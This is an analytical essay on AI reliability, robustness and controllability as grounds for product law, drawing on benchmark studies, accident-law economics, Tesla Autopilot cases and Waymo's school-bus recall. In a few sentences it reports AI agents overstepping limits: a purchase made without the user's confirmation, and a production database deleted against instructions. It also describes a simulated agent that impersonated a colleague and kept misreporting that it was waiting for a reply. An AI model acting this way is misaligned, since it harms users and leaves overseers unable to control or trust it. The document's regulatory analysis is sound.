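# AI failures of reliability, robustness and control as grounds for product regulation

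## Product safety law and the ways AI systems fail

Product safety law makes manufacturers responsible for dangerous goods. It developed around boilers, medicines, cars and toys, which mostly stay the same after they leave the factory. AI systems now steer cars, read medical scans, talk to children through toys and carry out tasks on people's computers, and some of their failures have injured people or damaged property. Legislators, regulators and courts therefore have to decide how far a manufacturer's duties should extend to developers, the companies that build AI models and systems. They also have to decide how much responsibility should rest with deployers, the organisations that use those systems in their own work or offer them to customers. Both decisions depend on what the law can do and how AI systems fail.

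### The tools of product law

A product safety regime sets safety requirements for a class of goods, checks that the goods meet them, and removes dangerous goods from use. Statutes tend to set general requirements (an electric kettle must not give its user a shock), and committees of engineers fill in the detail in technical standards, such as how much insulation the kettle needs. In the European Union, some of these are harmonised standards, and a maker who follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The check before sale is called conformity assessment. The maker does it for most goods and signs a declaration, but an outside body has to examine the design or the factory for riskier goods. The maker may then place the product on the market, which means making it available for sale or use for the first time. Most EU product duties arise at that moment.

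Some dangers show up only in use. Post-market monitoring is the maker's duty to watch how a product performs after sale and to act on any problems found. A recall is the formal correction or withdrawal of products that people already have; for software it is usually an update. Liability is the maker's legal duty to pay compensation after a product causes harm. Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the maker was careless. Under strict liability, the victim need only show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm.

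Lawmakers combine these tools in four main ways. One is to require approval before sale, as they do for medicines and the riskier medical devices. The company must produce evidence, which for a new medicine usually comes from clinical trials, and may not sell the product until an authority or certifying body accepts that evidence. This puts the burden of proof on the company but delays the product's release. It also rests on the assumption that the product on sale stays the same as the one tested.

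The United States regulates cars differently. Carmakers certify that their own models meet federal safety standards and can sell them without government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates defects afterwards and can order a recall. New designs reach the road quickly, but the public's protection depends on the regulator learning about failures early.

Ordinary consumer products often need no approval and have no specific standard to meet, only a general duty on sellers to make sure their goods are safe. Freshfields' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a law firm guide, describes the EU's version of this duty, in force since December 2024. When manufacturers judge whether a product is safe, they must now consider its cybersecurity, its effects on other products it connects to, and any ability it has to learn or predict. A general duty leaves few gaps,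 but someone still has to work out what "safe" means for a new kind of product.

The remaining arrangement is compensation after harm, which usually backs up one of the others. It needs no inspectors, because victims bring the cases, and the prospect of paying gives makers a reason to take care. It works badly where victims cannot trace their injury to the product or the maker has run out of money. Freshfields point out that in the EU, a breach of a mandatory safety requirement can also help a claimant establish that a product was defective.

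### Reliability, robustness and controllability

Reliability is how consistently a system does its task correctly across repeated, ordinary use. An assistant that sometimes gets the total of the same household bill wrong has a reliability problem, even if it is right on most days.

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when inputs are unusual, degraded or hostile. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service system that lacks robustness because it acts on "cancel my subscription" but not on "end my plan".

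Controllability is how far people can direct, correct and stop a system while it runs. Rabanser and colleagues cite two failures of controllability. OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and in a worse case, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

Definitions of these terms vary. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" as an umbrella term that covers robustness, consistency, predictability (whether a system's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad the failures are). For legal purposes the narrower senses seem more useful, because the remedies differ. Retraining may make a model total bills more consistently. A payment screen that the model cannot skip restores control over purchases even if the model does not improve.

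*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested the reliability of 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, sixteen answers in all. The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their estimated rate of getting all sixteen answers right averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

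These percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and they set a strict standard of sixteen straight successes. Individual human testers answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time. The types of questions the models got wrong matter more for the law. Across the wider pool of candidate questions, people did worst on categories such as logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and best on counting objects and reading text in images, where the models were among their weakest. Buyers who have watched a system solve a difficult deduction will naturally trust it to count, but their own sense of what is easy does not help them predict its mistakes.

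Demonstrations mislead in a similar way, because a customer who sees only a vendor's best run can hardly tell a dependable system from an erratic one. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Postman, gave 19 models five attempts at each of several hundred tasks involving simulated web services. The models scored between 85% and 92% when one successful attempt was enough to pass a task, but between 42% and 86% when all five attempts had to succeed.

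There is some disagreement about whether AI systems are becoming more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks for AI agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves, such as browsing, running code or sending messages. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but reliability rose only a little. Kelly and colleagues tested newer models and found large gains between versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on the sixteen-answer measure and GPT-6.2 Astra 92.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable went from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. But their test used single questions with no tools or actions, so it doesn't show whether agents have improved as much.

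### Why testing gives weaker assurance

Engineers establish the safety of a conventional machine by combining tests with knowledge of its mechanism. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a rate too low to verify through test flights alone. Because engineers know the mechanism, they can test a part at the worst load it will meet and infer that it will hold at lighter ones. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, and its developer has no comparable account of the mechanism. The developer therefore cannot infer from the system's success on a hard input that it will succeed on an easier one.

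Testers also cannot try every input, because anyone may type any sentence or show a camera any scene. A test covers only a sample, which often reveals little about how a model will handle similar inputs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the other three in the same family. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and made few mistakes on the rest, so a tester who chose another variant would have passed nearly all of them. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports the same weakness when questions are reworded. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, the median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had answered correctly in their original form. For the worst model, the share was 82%.

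The same model also behaves differently at different settings. Developers now let customers choose how much a model reasons before it answers, which affects cost and speed. When Kelly and colleagues turned this setting from high to low on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its sixteen-answer score on mathematical and symbolic questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on visual questions barely changed. A deployer who picks the cheaper setting may therefore be selling a product whose reliability nobody has measured, and the developer's published figure will not show it.

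Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim holds only for the exact configuration that the engineers tested, and that if anyone changes the model, prompt, tools or workflow, the affected parts need testing again. Such changes can happen without the deployer doing anything. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed requests for it to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. A product built on the older model would have become a different product. This is a problem for product law because updates are also the main means of recall, and each repair can introduce a fault that the original tests did not cover.

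### Tasks with many steps

An agent's task may involve dozens of actions, and small error rates can add up. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and any single error ruins the result. If the steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one has no bearing on the others, their probabilities multiply:

0.98 × 0.98 × … × 0.98 (50 times) = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

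The agent completes about 36% of its tasks. To complete 90%, it would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time, which means about one error in 475 steps.

The result of that calculation depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. The 98% figure alone implies only that the agent completes between 0% and 98% of its tasks. Runs contain one error on average (50 steps at 2% each), but the errors can be spread evenly across runs or concentrated in a few. If every run contains exactly one error, no task succeeds. If the errors all fall in the same runs, 2% of runs go wrong at every step and the other 98% have no errors. Independence gives a result between these extremes, and whether real agents' errors are independent has to be measured.

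AI models mostly seem to do better on long chains of tasks than their success rates on single tasks would predict. Wan and colleagues chained up to 20 of their web-service tasks and compared the results with the product of the single-task success rates. Multiplication predicted that 41% of the longest chains would succeed, and 74% did, after the researchers excluded two groups of chains that look unfair or unsolved. Part of this gap arises because the graders checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on. The rest is probably because a model that succeeds at the start of a chain tends to succeed at the remainder. *Humanity's First Exam* reports a similar result. Sixteen independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being correct, would all be correct about 61% of the time, but the best models achieved 86%.

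The same dispute concerns time as well as steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work would then have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the failure rate falls as the task proceeds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that such data cannot distinguish a falling failure rate from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, in which the hard ones fail early and the easy ones continue. In either case, extrapolation is least reliable at the high success rates that would matter most to regulators. Ord notes that two curves fit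 the data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 in the length of task that an agent could complete 99% of the time.

Bunched errors mean fewer bad runs, but a bad run may go very wrong, so they do not clearly make a system safer. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that long tasks tend to end either well or in a serious derailment that researchers cannot yet reliably predict. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such derailment in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

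Their study of 95 failed runs suggests that such failures can be prevented. Half of the original errors occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the final failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so these figures may not be exact. Still, if the record usually contains such evidence, a separate program that reads it and checks for mistakes could catch many of these errors, and the agent's designer is best able to build one.

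### When a duty on developers is justified

The law should not necessarily require developers to prevent every failure they could prevent, because precautions cost money and users can take them too. Two ideas from accident law help to divide responsibility for precautions between developers and users.

One comes from a shipping case. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore since the previous afternoon; had he been aboard, nearby tugs could have kept her afloat. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, held that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours, and cut the owner's compensation for the sinking. Judge Learned Hand's reasoning has become known as the Hand formula. Let P be the probability of the accident, L the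 loss if it happens, and B the burden of the precaution. A party that omits the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the more exact test compares B with the *reduction* in expected loss: B < (P₀ − P₁) × L, where P₀ is the probability of harm without the precaution and P₁ is the probability with it.

Hand was judging one party's conduct. When several parties could each take precautions, all of them or none may be careless under his formula, and the formula does not by itself determine who should act. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed looking for the cheapest cost avoider, the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) turned this into a rule for strict liability, under which the loss should fall on whoever is in the best position to compare the cost of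 accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. A court then only has to identify that party and need not work out the right precaution itself.

In a hypothetical example, a developer sells a household assistant that can switch on an electric hob, and 500,000 homes use it. Occasionally it misunderstands a remark and turns on the hob when nobody is in the kitchen. Each home has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fire from this cause each year, and a fire costs $300,000 on average. The expected total is ten fires and $3 million in losses a year, or $6 per home.

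The developer could add a lock that keeps the hob off until somebody presses a button on the hob itself. The lock costs $400,000 a year across all homes, or $0.80 per home, and prevents nine fires in ten, which saves $5.40 per home, so it is justified under Hand's comparison. Users could check the kitchen and the assistant's log for two minutes a week. If their time is valued at $20 an hour, that costs about $35 a year per home, and if it prevents half the fires it saves only $3. The neighbour in the flat above can do almost nothing. The developer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider. If the lock cost $8 per home, the developer might still be the cheapest avoider, but a duty to fit it would cost more than the fires it prevented.

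P is the hardest term to estimate. With these figures, the lock pays for itself as long as the yearly chance of fire is above roughly 1 in 340,000 per home. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the developer would need about a million home-years of use without a fire. No test before sale comes near that, but half a million homes provide it in two years. For rare harms from learned systems, monitoring after sale therefore has to provide much of the evidence that testing provides for a kettle.

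From these ideas comes a test for placing a duty on developers. A duty is justified when:

1. the harm is serious and falls on people who cannot judge the risk;
2. the harm is foreseeable;
3. the developer can prevent it at lower cost than the user or the victim;
4. someone can check whether the developer has complied.

Seriousness is the L in Hand's formula. The rest of the first condition addresses an objection economists often raise, which is that buyers who know how dangerous a product is will pay more for a safer one, so makers will supply it without any legal duty. Hylton (2013) cites the best-known statement of this view, an article by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, which concluded that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products. Hylton also cites the reply by John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, who called the case easy. The objection is strongest where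 buyers are well informed and bear the harm themselves. It is much weaker where the victim is a child, a pedestrian or an upstairs neighbour, or where even a careful buyer would be misled about what the system can do. The mismatch between human and machine errors suggests that many careful buyers would be.

Foreseeability corresponds to P, the probability of harm, since nobody can weigh a precaution against a danger that nobody could have expected. It also covers foreseeable misuse, which is use that breaks the instructions in a way the maker could have predicted. The developer need not foresee the exact sentence that makes the assistant heat the hob. It is enough that assistants of this type are known to misunderstand people and that this one controls a hob.

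Calabresi's contribution was to ask which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and for AI that will not always be the developer. The deployer may have chosen the cheaper reasoning setting or connected the model to the payment system. It also matters whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. But human review takes time, as the two minutes a week in the kitchen showed, and a developer who relies on it has moved part of the burden B onto the user.

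The condition about checking comes from the practical needs of a safety regime, not from Hand or Calabresi. If an inspector cannot tell compliance from non-compliance, careless developers can save the money that careful ones spend on precautions. An inspector can confirm that the hob stays cold until someone presses the button, but cannot check a duty to make the assistant "reliable" until the law defines what counts as a failure, in what conditions of use, and on what evidence. Pan and colleagues require the same three things of any reliability claim. The sixteen-answer measure is one example of such a specification for simple questions. Agreed measures are much less developed for agents that act over hours in other people's systems, so for these a regulator may do better to require particular safeguards than a level of performance.

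## Tesla Autopilot and the supervising driver

When developers cannot stop an AI system from failing, they often rely on a person to watch it and take over. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes a car while the driver supervises, is a good test of that safeguard. The US road safety regulator and a Florida jury have both examined crashes in which the driver was not watching.

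### Partial automation and attention

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades driving automation from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Autopilot is Level 2, or partial automation. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing summary of an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the two features that Autopilot combines. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road throughout, take over whenever the system cannot handle a situation, and obey traffic laws as if driving by hand.

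People tend to watch an automated system less closely as they come to trust it, which engineers call automation complacency. The trust is reasonable up to a point, because a driver who has seen the car hold its lane for a thousand miles has good evidence that it will do so for the next mile. Watching the road with nothing to do is also dull. Improving the system can make the problem worse, because the driver sees fewer mistakes and gets less practice correcting them.

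A better system could cause more crashes if it makes drivers less attentive. Suppose a car meets a hazard it cannot handle once every 1,000 miles, and its driver is inattentive 1% of the time. If the two are independent, they coincide about once in 100,000 miles. An update then reduces such hazards to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and is now inattentive 20% of the time. The two now coincide about once in 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. The update improves safety only if inattention stays below 10%.

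A car's design can affect how closely the driver pays attention. NHTSA found that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to trust it, because it was easy to switch on and did much of the driving. It also found that the system had only weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

### The 956 crashes

That finding came from NHTSA's engineering analysis EA22002, which ran from June 2022 to April 2024 and covered about two million Teslas. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside 489 because there was too little data, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation.

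They sorted the remaining 467 crashes into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example on a wet surface. In the other 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. Thirteen of the crashes killed a total of 14 people, and 54 people were injured across all 467.

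These counts are not adjusted for miles driven, so they cannot show whether Teslas on Autopilot crash more or less often than other cars. NHTSA based its conclusion on the pattern of crashes, which was the same across all Tesla models and hardware versions, and on comparisons with other makers' systems. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and said this gap had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

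The product's name may have widened the gap. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in a lawsuit over one of these crashes, quotes NHTSA's view that "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, and that other makers generally chose words like "assist". But Mary Cummings, an expert witness against Tesla, acknowledged that she had no empirical data showing that the name confused users.

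### A recall to change drivers' behaviour

In December 2023 Tesla filed recall 23V838 for the cars under investigation. The stated defect was that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". No part had broken or departed from its design. The remedy was a software update with more effective warnings and a clearer display of which features were on. The recall did not restrict Autosteer to the types of road Tesla had designed it for.

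The update reached the cars quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had remedied about 90% of them by the first report in spring 2024, and 2,007,492 of 2,031,220, or 98.8%, by the end of 2025. But the Autopilot recall was supposed to change what drivers do, and the completion rate doesn't measure that. In a recall for cracked brake hoses, a similar rate would be nearly enough to show that the recall had worked, because replacing the hose fixes the defect.

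On the day NHTSA closed the main investigation, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with a reported injury. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. The crash count proves little without the number of miles driven, but the agency's own tests are stronger evidence. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that, with the camera obscured, NHTSA could find no difference between updated and older software in when the warnings to the driver began.

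The agency then asked Tesla how it had developed and verified the fix. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *NHTSA requests detailed data from Tesla on effectiveness of Autopilot OTA recall*, NHTSA asked what use Tesla had made of behavioural science and whether the jobs of the people who evaluated driver behaviour still existed. NHTSA opened the query more than two and a half years ago and does not appear to have closed it. In November 2026 it opened a similar query into a software recall of Waymo's driverless taxis.

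### Drivers who do not know the car needs help

Even an attentive driver may not realise that the system has stopped detecting its surroundings properly. NHTSA opened a newer engineering analysis of this problem, EA26002, in March 2026. It covers an estimated 3.2 million cars equipped with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that also drives on city streets but still requires supervision.

FSD relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains that when Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view was degraded. In the nine crashes that led to the analysis, one fatal, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes of this type in Tesla's responses. In these, FSD had lost track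 of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla has since developed an update to the detection software. It began work on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. There may have been more than nine relevant crashes, as Tesla told the agency that limits in its data prevented it from identifying them all consistently.

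A driver can see glare or dust but cannot see how it affects what the cameras detect. The first sign that the car has missed a vehicle ahead is often that it fails to slow down, and a driver who waits for that sign loses some of the time needed to brake. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency also demanded material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

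If NHTSA finds a safety defect in its investigation and Tesla does not act, a panel would decide whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its answers.

### The Benavides verdict

The lawsuit concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on the evening of 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S home along an undivided two-lane road with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. The two sides disputed which Autopilot features still worked after that. McGee then dropped a phone and reached down for it.

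The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no warning and did not brake. It ran through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. McGee admitted that a driver watching the road would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about eleven seconds at that speed.

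In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported, and McGee had settled separately. Another law firm, WSHB, which writes from the defence side, calls the verdict the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

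In an earlier fatal case, a jury cleared Tesla. The driver, who was among those suing, had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides was the first of these trials in which the victim was a third party, who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, which does not appear to have ruled yet. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of those three states want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to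 cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The cap would cut them from $200 million to a little under $130 million.

### Tesla's defence and the reply

Tesla argued that McGee had received ample warning and was responsible for the crash. Each time a driver switches on Autosteer, the car displays a message to keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The manual restricts Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads. McGee testified that he understood the car would not stop for stop signs and that watching for them was his job. Tesla also pointed to SAE guidance that left the driver to decide when and where to use a Level 2 system, and argued that no manufacturer has to make its product foolproof.

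The experts who testified against Tesla conceded points that support this argument. They acknowledged that drivers without Autopilot also get distracted by phones, that some have run the same stop sign, and that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have prevented McGee from accelerating.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports the appeal, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot in places like the crash site, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. None was standard in 2019, and the last could make a car brake for nonexistent hazards and be hit from behind. The Chamber argues that makers will add fewer safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for leaving out others.

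The plaintiffs replied that McGee's misuse was predictable and that Tesla should have designed for it. Florida law gives this argument a firm basis. One of its two tests for a defect is whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks.

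There was strong evidence that Tesla could foresee the misuse. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, recommended that Tesla and five other makers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention. According to the District Court, Tesla did not respond. When a driver ignored repeated warnings, Autopilot imposed a "strikeout" and switched itself off, but the driver could restart it by putting the car in park and back into drive. McGee's own car recorded 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the final trip, and McGee often restarted Autopilot this way.

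On alternative designs, the plaintiffs' experts testified that General Motors was already blocking its Super Cruise system on unsuitable roads. One of them thought that making drivers wait longer to use Autopilot again after a strikeout would have prevented the crash. The Chamber may also be correct that such road blocks were not industry custom, since one maker can offer a feature that most do not. Its objection about false braking does not apply to a longer wait, which would disable Autopilot only for drivers who keep ignoring the warnings.

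Much of the disagreement is about the period over which to compare McGee and Tesla. The court's order records that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed to avoid the crash, since he needed only to look up. Over the preceding three months Tesla was better placed, because it had a record of McGee's inattention and could have changed how the car responded to it. If the question is who can prevent such accidents most cheaply, the longer period seems right for judging a design, because a design applies to every driver on every trip. The people beside the Tahoe could not have protected themselves in either period.

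Causation is the weaker part of the plaintiffs' case. Even if Autopilot had been locked, McGee might still have reached for the phone. But McGee testified that he believed Autopilot would stop for a parked car, which would make reaching for the phone seem less dangerous. The judge left the question to the jury because an injury can have more than one substantial cause. The question will recur, since some crashes have little to do with driver complacency. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports a recent fatal crash in Texas in which investigators found that the driver "overrode" Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

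### What a maker can leave to the supervisor

The Benavides verdict is one jury's application of one state's law, and the appeals court may reverse it. But NHTSA reached a similar view of Autopilot from hundreds of other crashes. Together, the verdict and NHTSA's findings make it hard to argue that a maker has dealt with a risk once it has told somebody to watch for it. The jury still assigned the driver two-thirds of the blame, so the maker's duty adds to the supervisor's.

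A maker that relies on a supervisor should have to show that people do supervise, and that they learn of a problem in time to act. Some of this is easy to check. An inspector can find out in one drive whether Autosteer will switch on along a two-lane road with junctions, or how long a strikeout lasts. Testing whether a camera alert comes early enough requires trials in glare and fog. Only records from the road can show whether drivers have become more attentive, and the maker holds most of those records.

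Getting these records was a problem in both the lawsuit and the FSD investigation. Electrek reports that Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have certain data from the crash, that an outside researcher retrieved the data, and that in October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations. A rule requiring manufacturers to keep drivers attentive would therefore also need to require them to preserve and disclose the data.

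Such duties would also have to apply before the harm accumulates. The safety board made its recommendations in 2017, Tesla filed the recall in December 2023, and the Benavides jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash. Throughout that time, the main protection against an inattentive driver was a warning the driver could ignore.

Tesla has meanwhile begun operating cars without a supervising driver. On 3 September 2026 it started commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no conventional steering wheel or pedals. If a Cybercab runs a stop sign, Tesla will therefore not be able to argue that the passenger should have braked. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), opened the day service began, examines how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards.

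## Waymo robotaxis and the school bus recall

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in a growing number of US cities. By its own figures, they injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but they have repeatedly driven past school buses while children were getting on or off. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025, but many of the reported incidents came after the fix. This raises doubts about whether a recall can repair learned behaviour, and about how far a good overall safety record should excuse such failures.

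### Atlanta and Austin

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until it has finished picking up or dropping off children. The rule protects children who may be crossing the road where the bus hides them from view.

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing near children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

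By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 more incidents and had asked Waymo to stop operating during usual school pick-up and drop-off times. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025). On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

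### How the cars came to move off too early

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then set off again before the bus had finished its stop. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. This feature had not caused the problem before a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved to get out of the way.

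Two sensible rules conflicted, and the car followed the wrong one. A test of whether the car recognises a school bus and stops for it could easily have missed the problem, because the car did both. To catch it, the tester would also have had to keep the bus there long enough for the car to start moving again.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in incidents. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it installed the fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It reported to NHTSA 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

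### Incidents after the fix

Recalls of physical parts tend to be slow, because owners have to receive a letter and bring the car in. Waymo owns all its cars, so it had nobody to notify, and it finished the software update three weeks before it filed the recall. Tesla's Autopilot recall was also a software update, but it took far longer to reach as large a share of Tesla's cars.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into whether the repair had worked. NHTSA said it opened the query because most of the incidents found in its evaluation happened after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025. It will also try to find out what caused the incidents.

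The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix was probably much longer, and the fleet was growing. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it, the monthly number would have fallen from ten to three. But three a month would still be too many for a fault that the company had reported as repaired.

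Mistakes by remote assistants, who advise the cars from a distance, may also have contributed to some of the later incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, is examining the Austin cases, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading pupils. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms.

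In this case the car had sent the right question to a person, who answered it wrongly, so no correction to the car's rules about priority vehicles would have prevented the error. To a bystander, it would still look like the defect in the recall, because a car that had stopped for a bus set off too early. Whether the recall worked therefore depends partly on whether the defect is the conflict between the two rules, which Waymo may have repaired, or driving past stopped school buses, which it had not stopped. The second definition seems better for a safety regime, because a child crossing the road is in the same danger whatever the cause.

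The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but it intends to issue safety recommendations.

### What would prove a repair

As with Tesla's recall, the number of updated cars shows only how many have the new software. Someone still has to show that the software behaves differently in the situation that led to the recall, and that situation may be rare.

Suppose the cars wrongly passed one in every 1,000 stopped school buses before a fix, and the developer says the rate is now below one in 10,000. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of meeting *n* buses without a violation would be (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. The regulator would therefore need to see about 30,000 encounters without a violation before it could be 95% confident in the claim. A single violation would raise the number needed to about 47,000.

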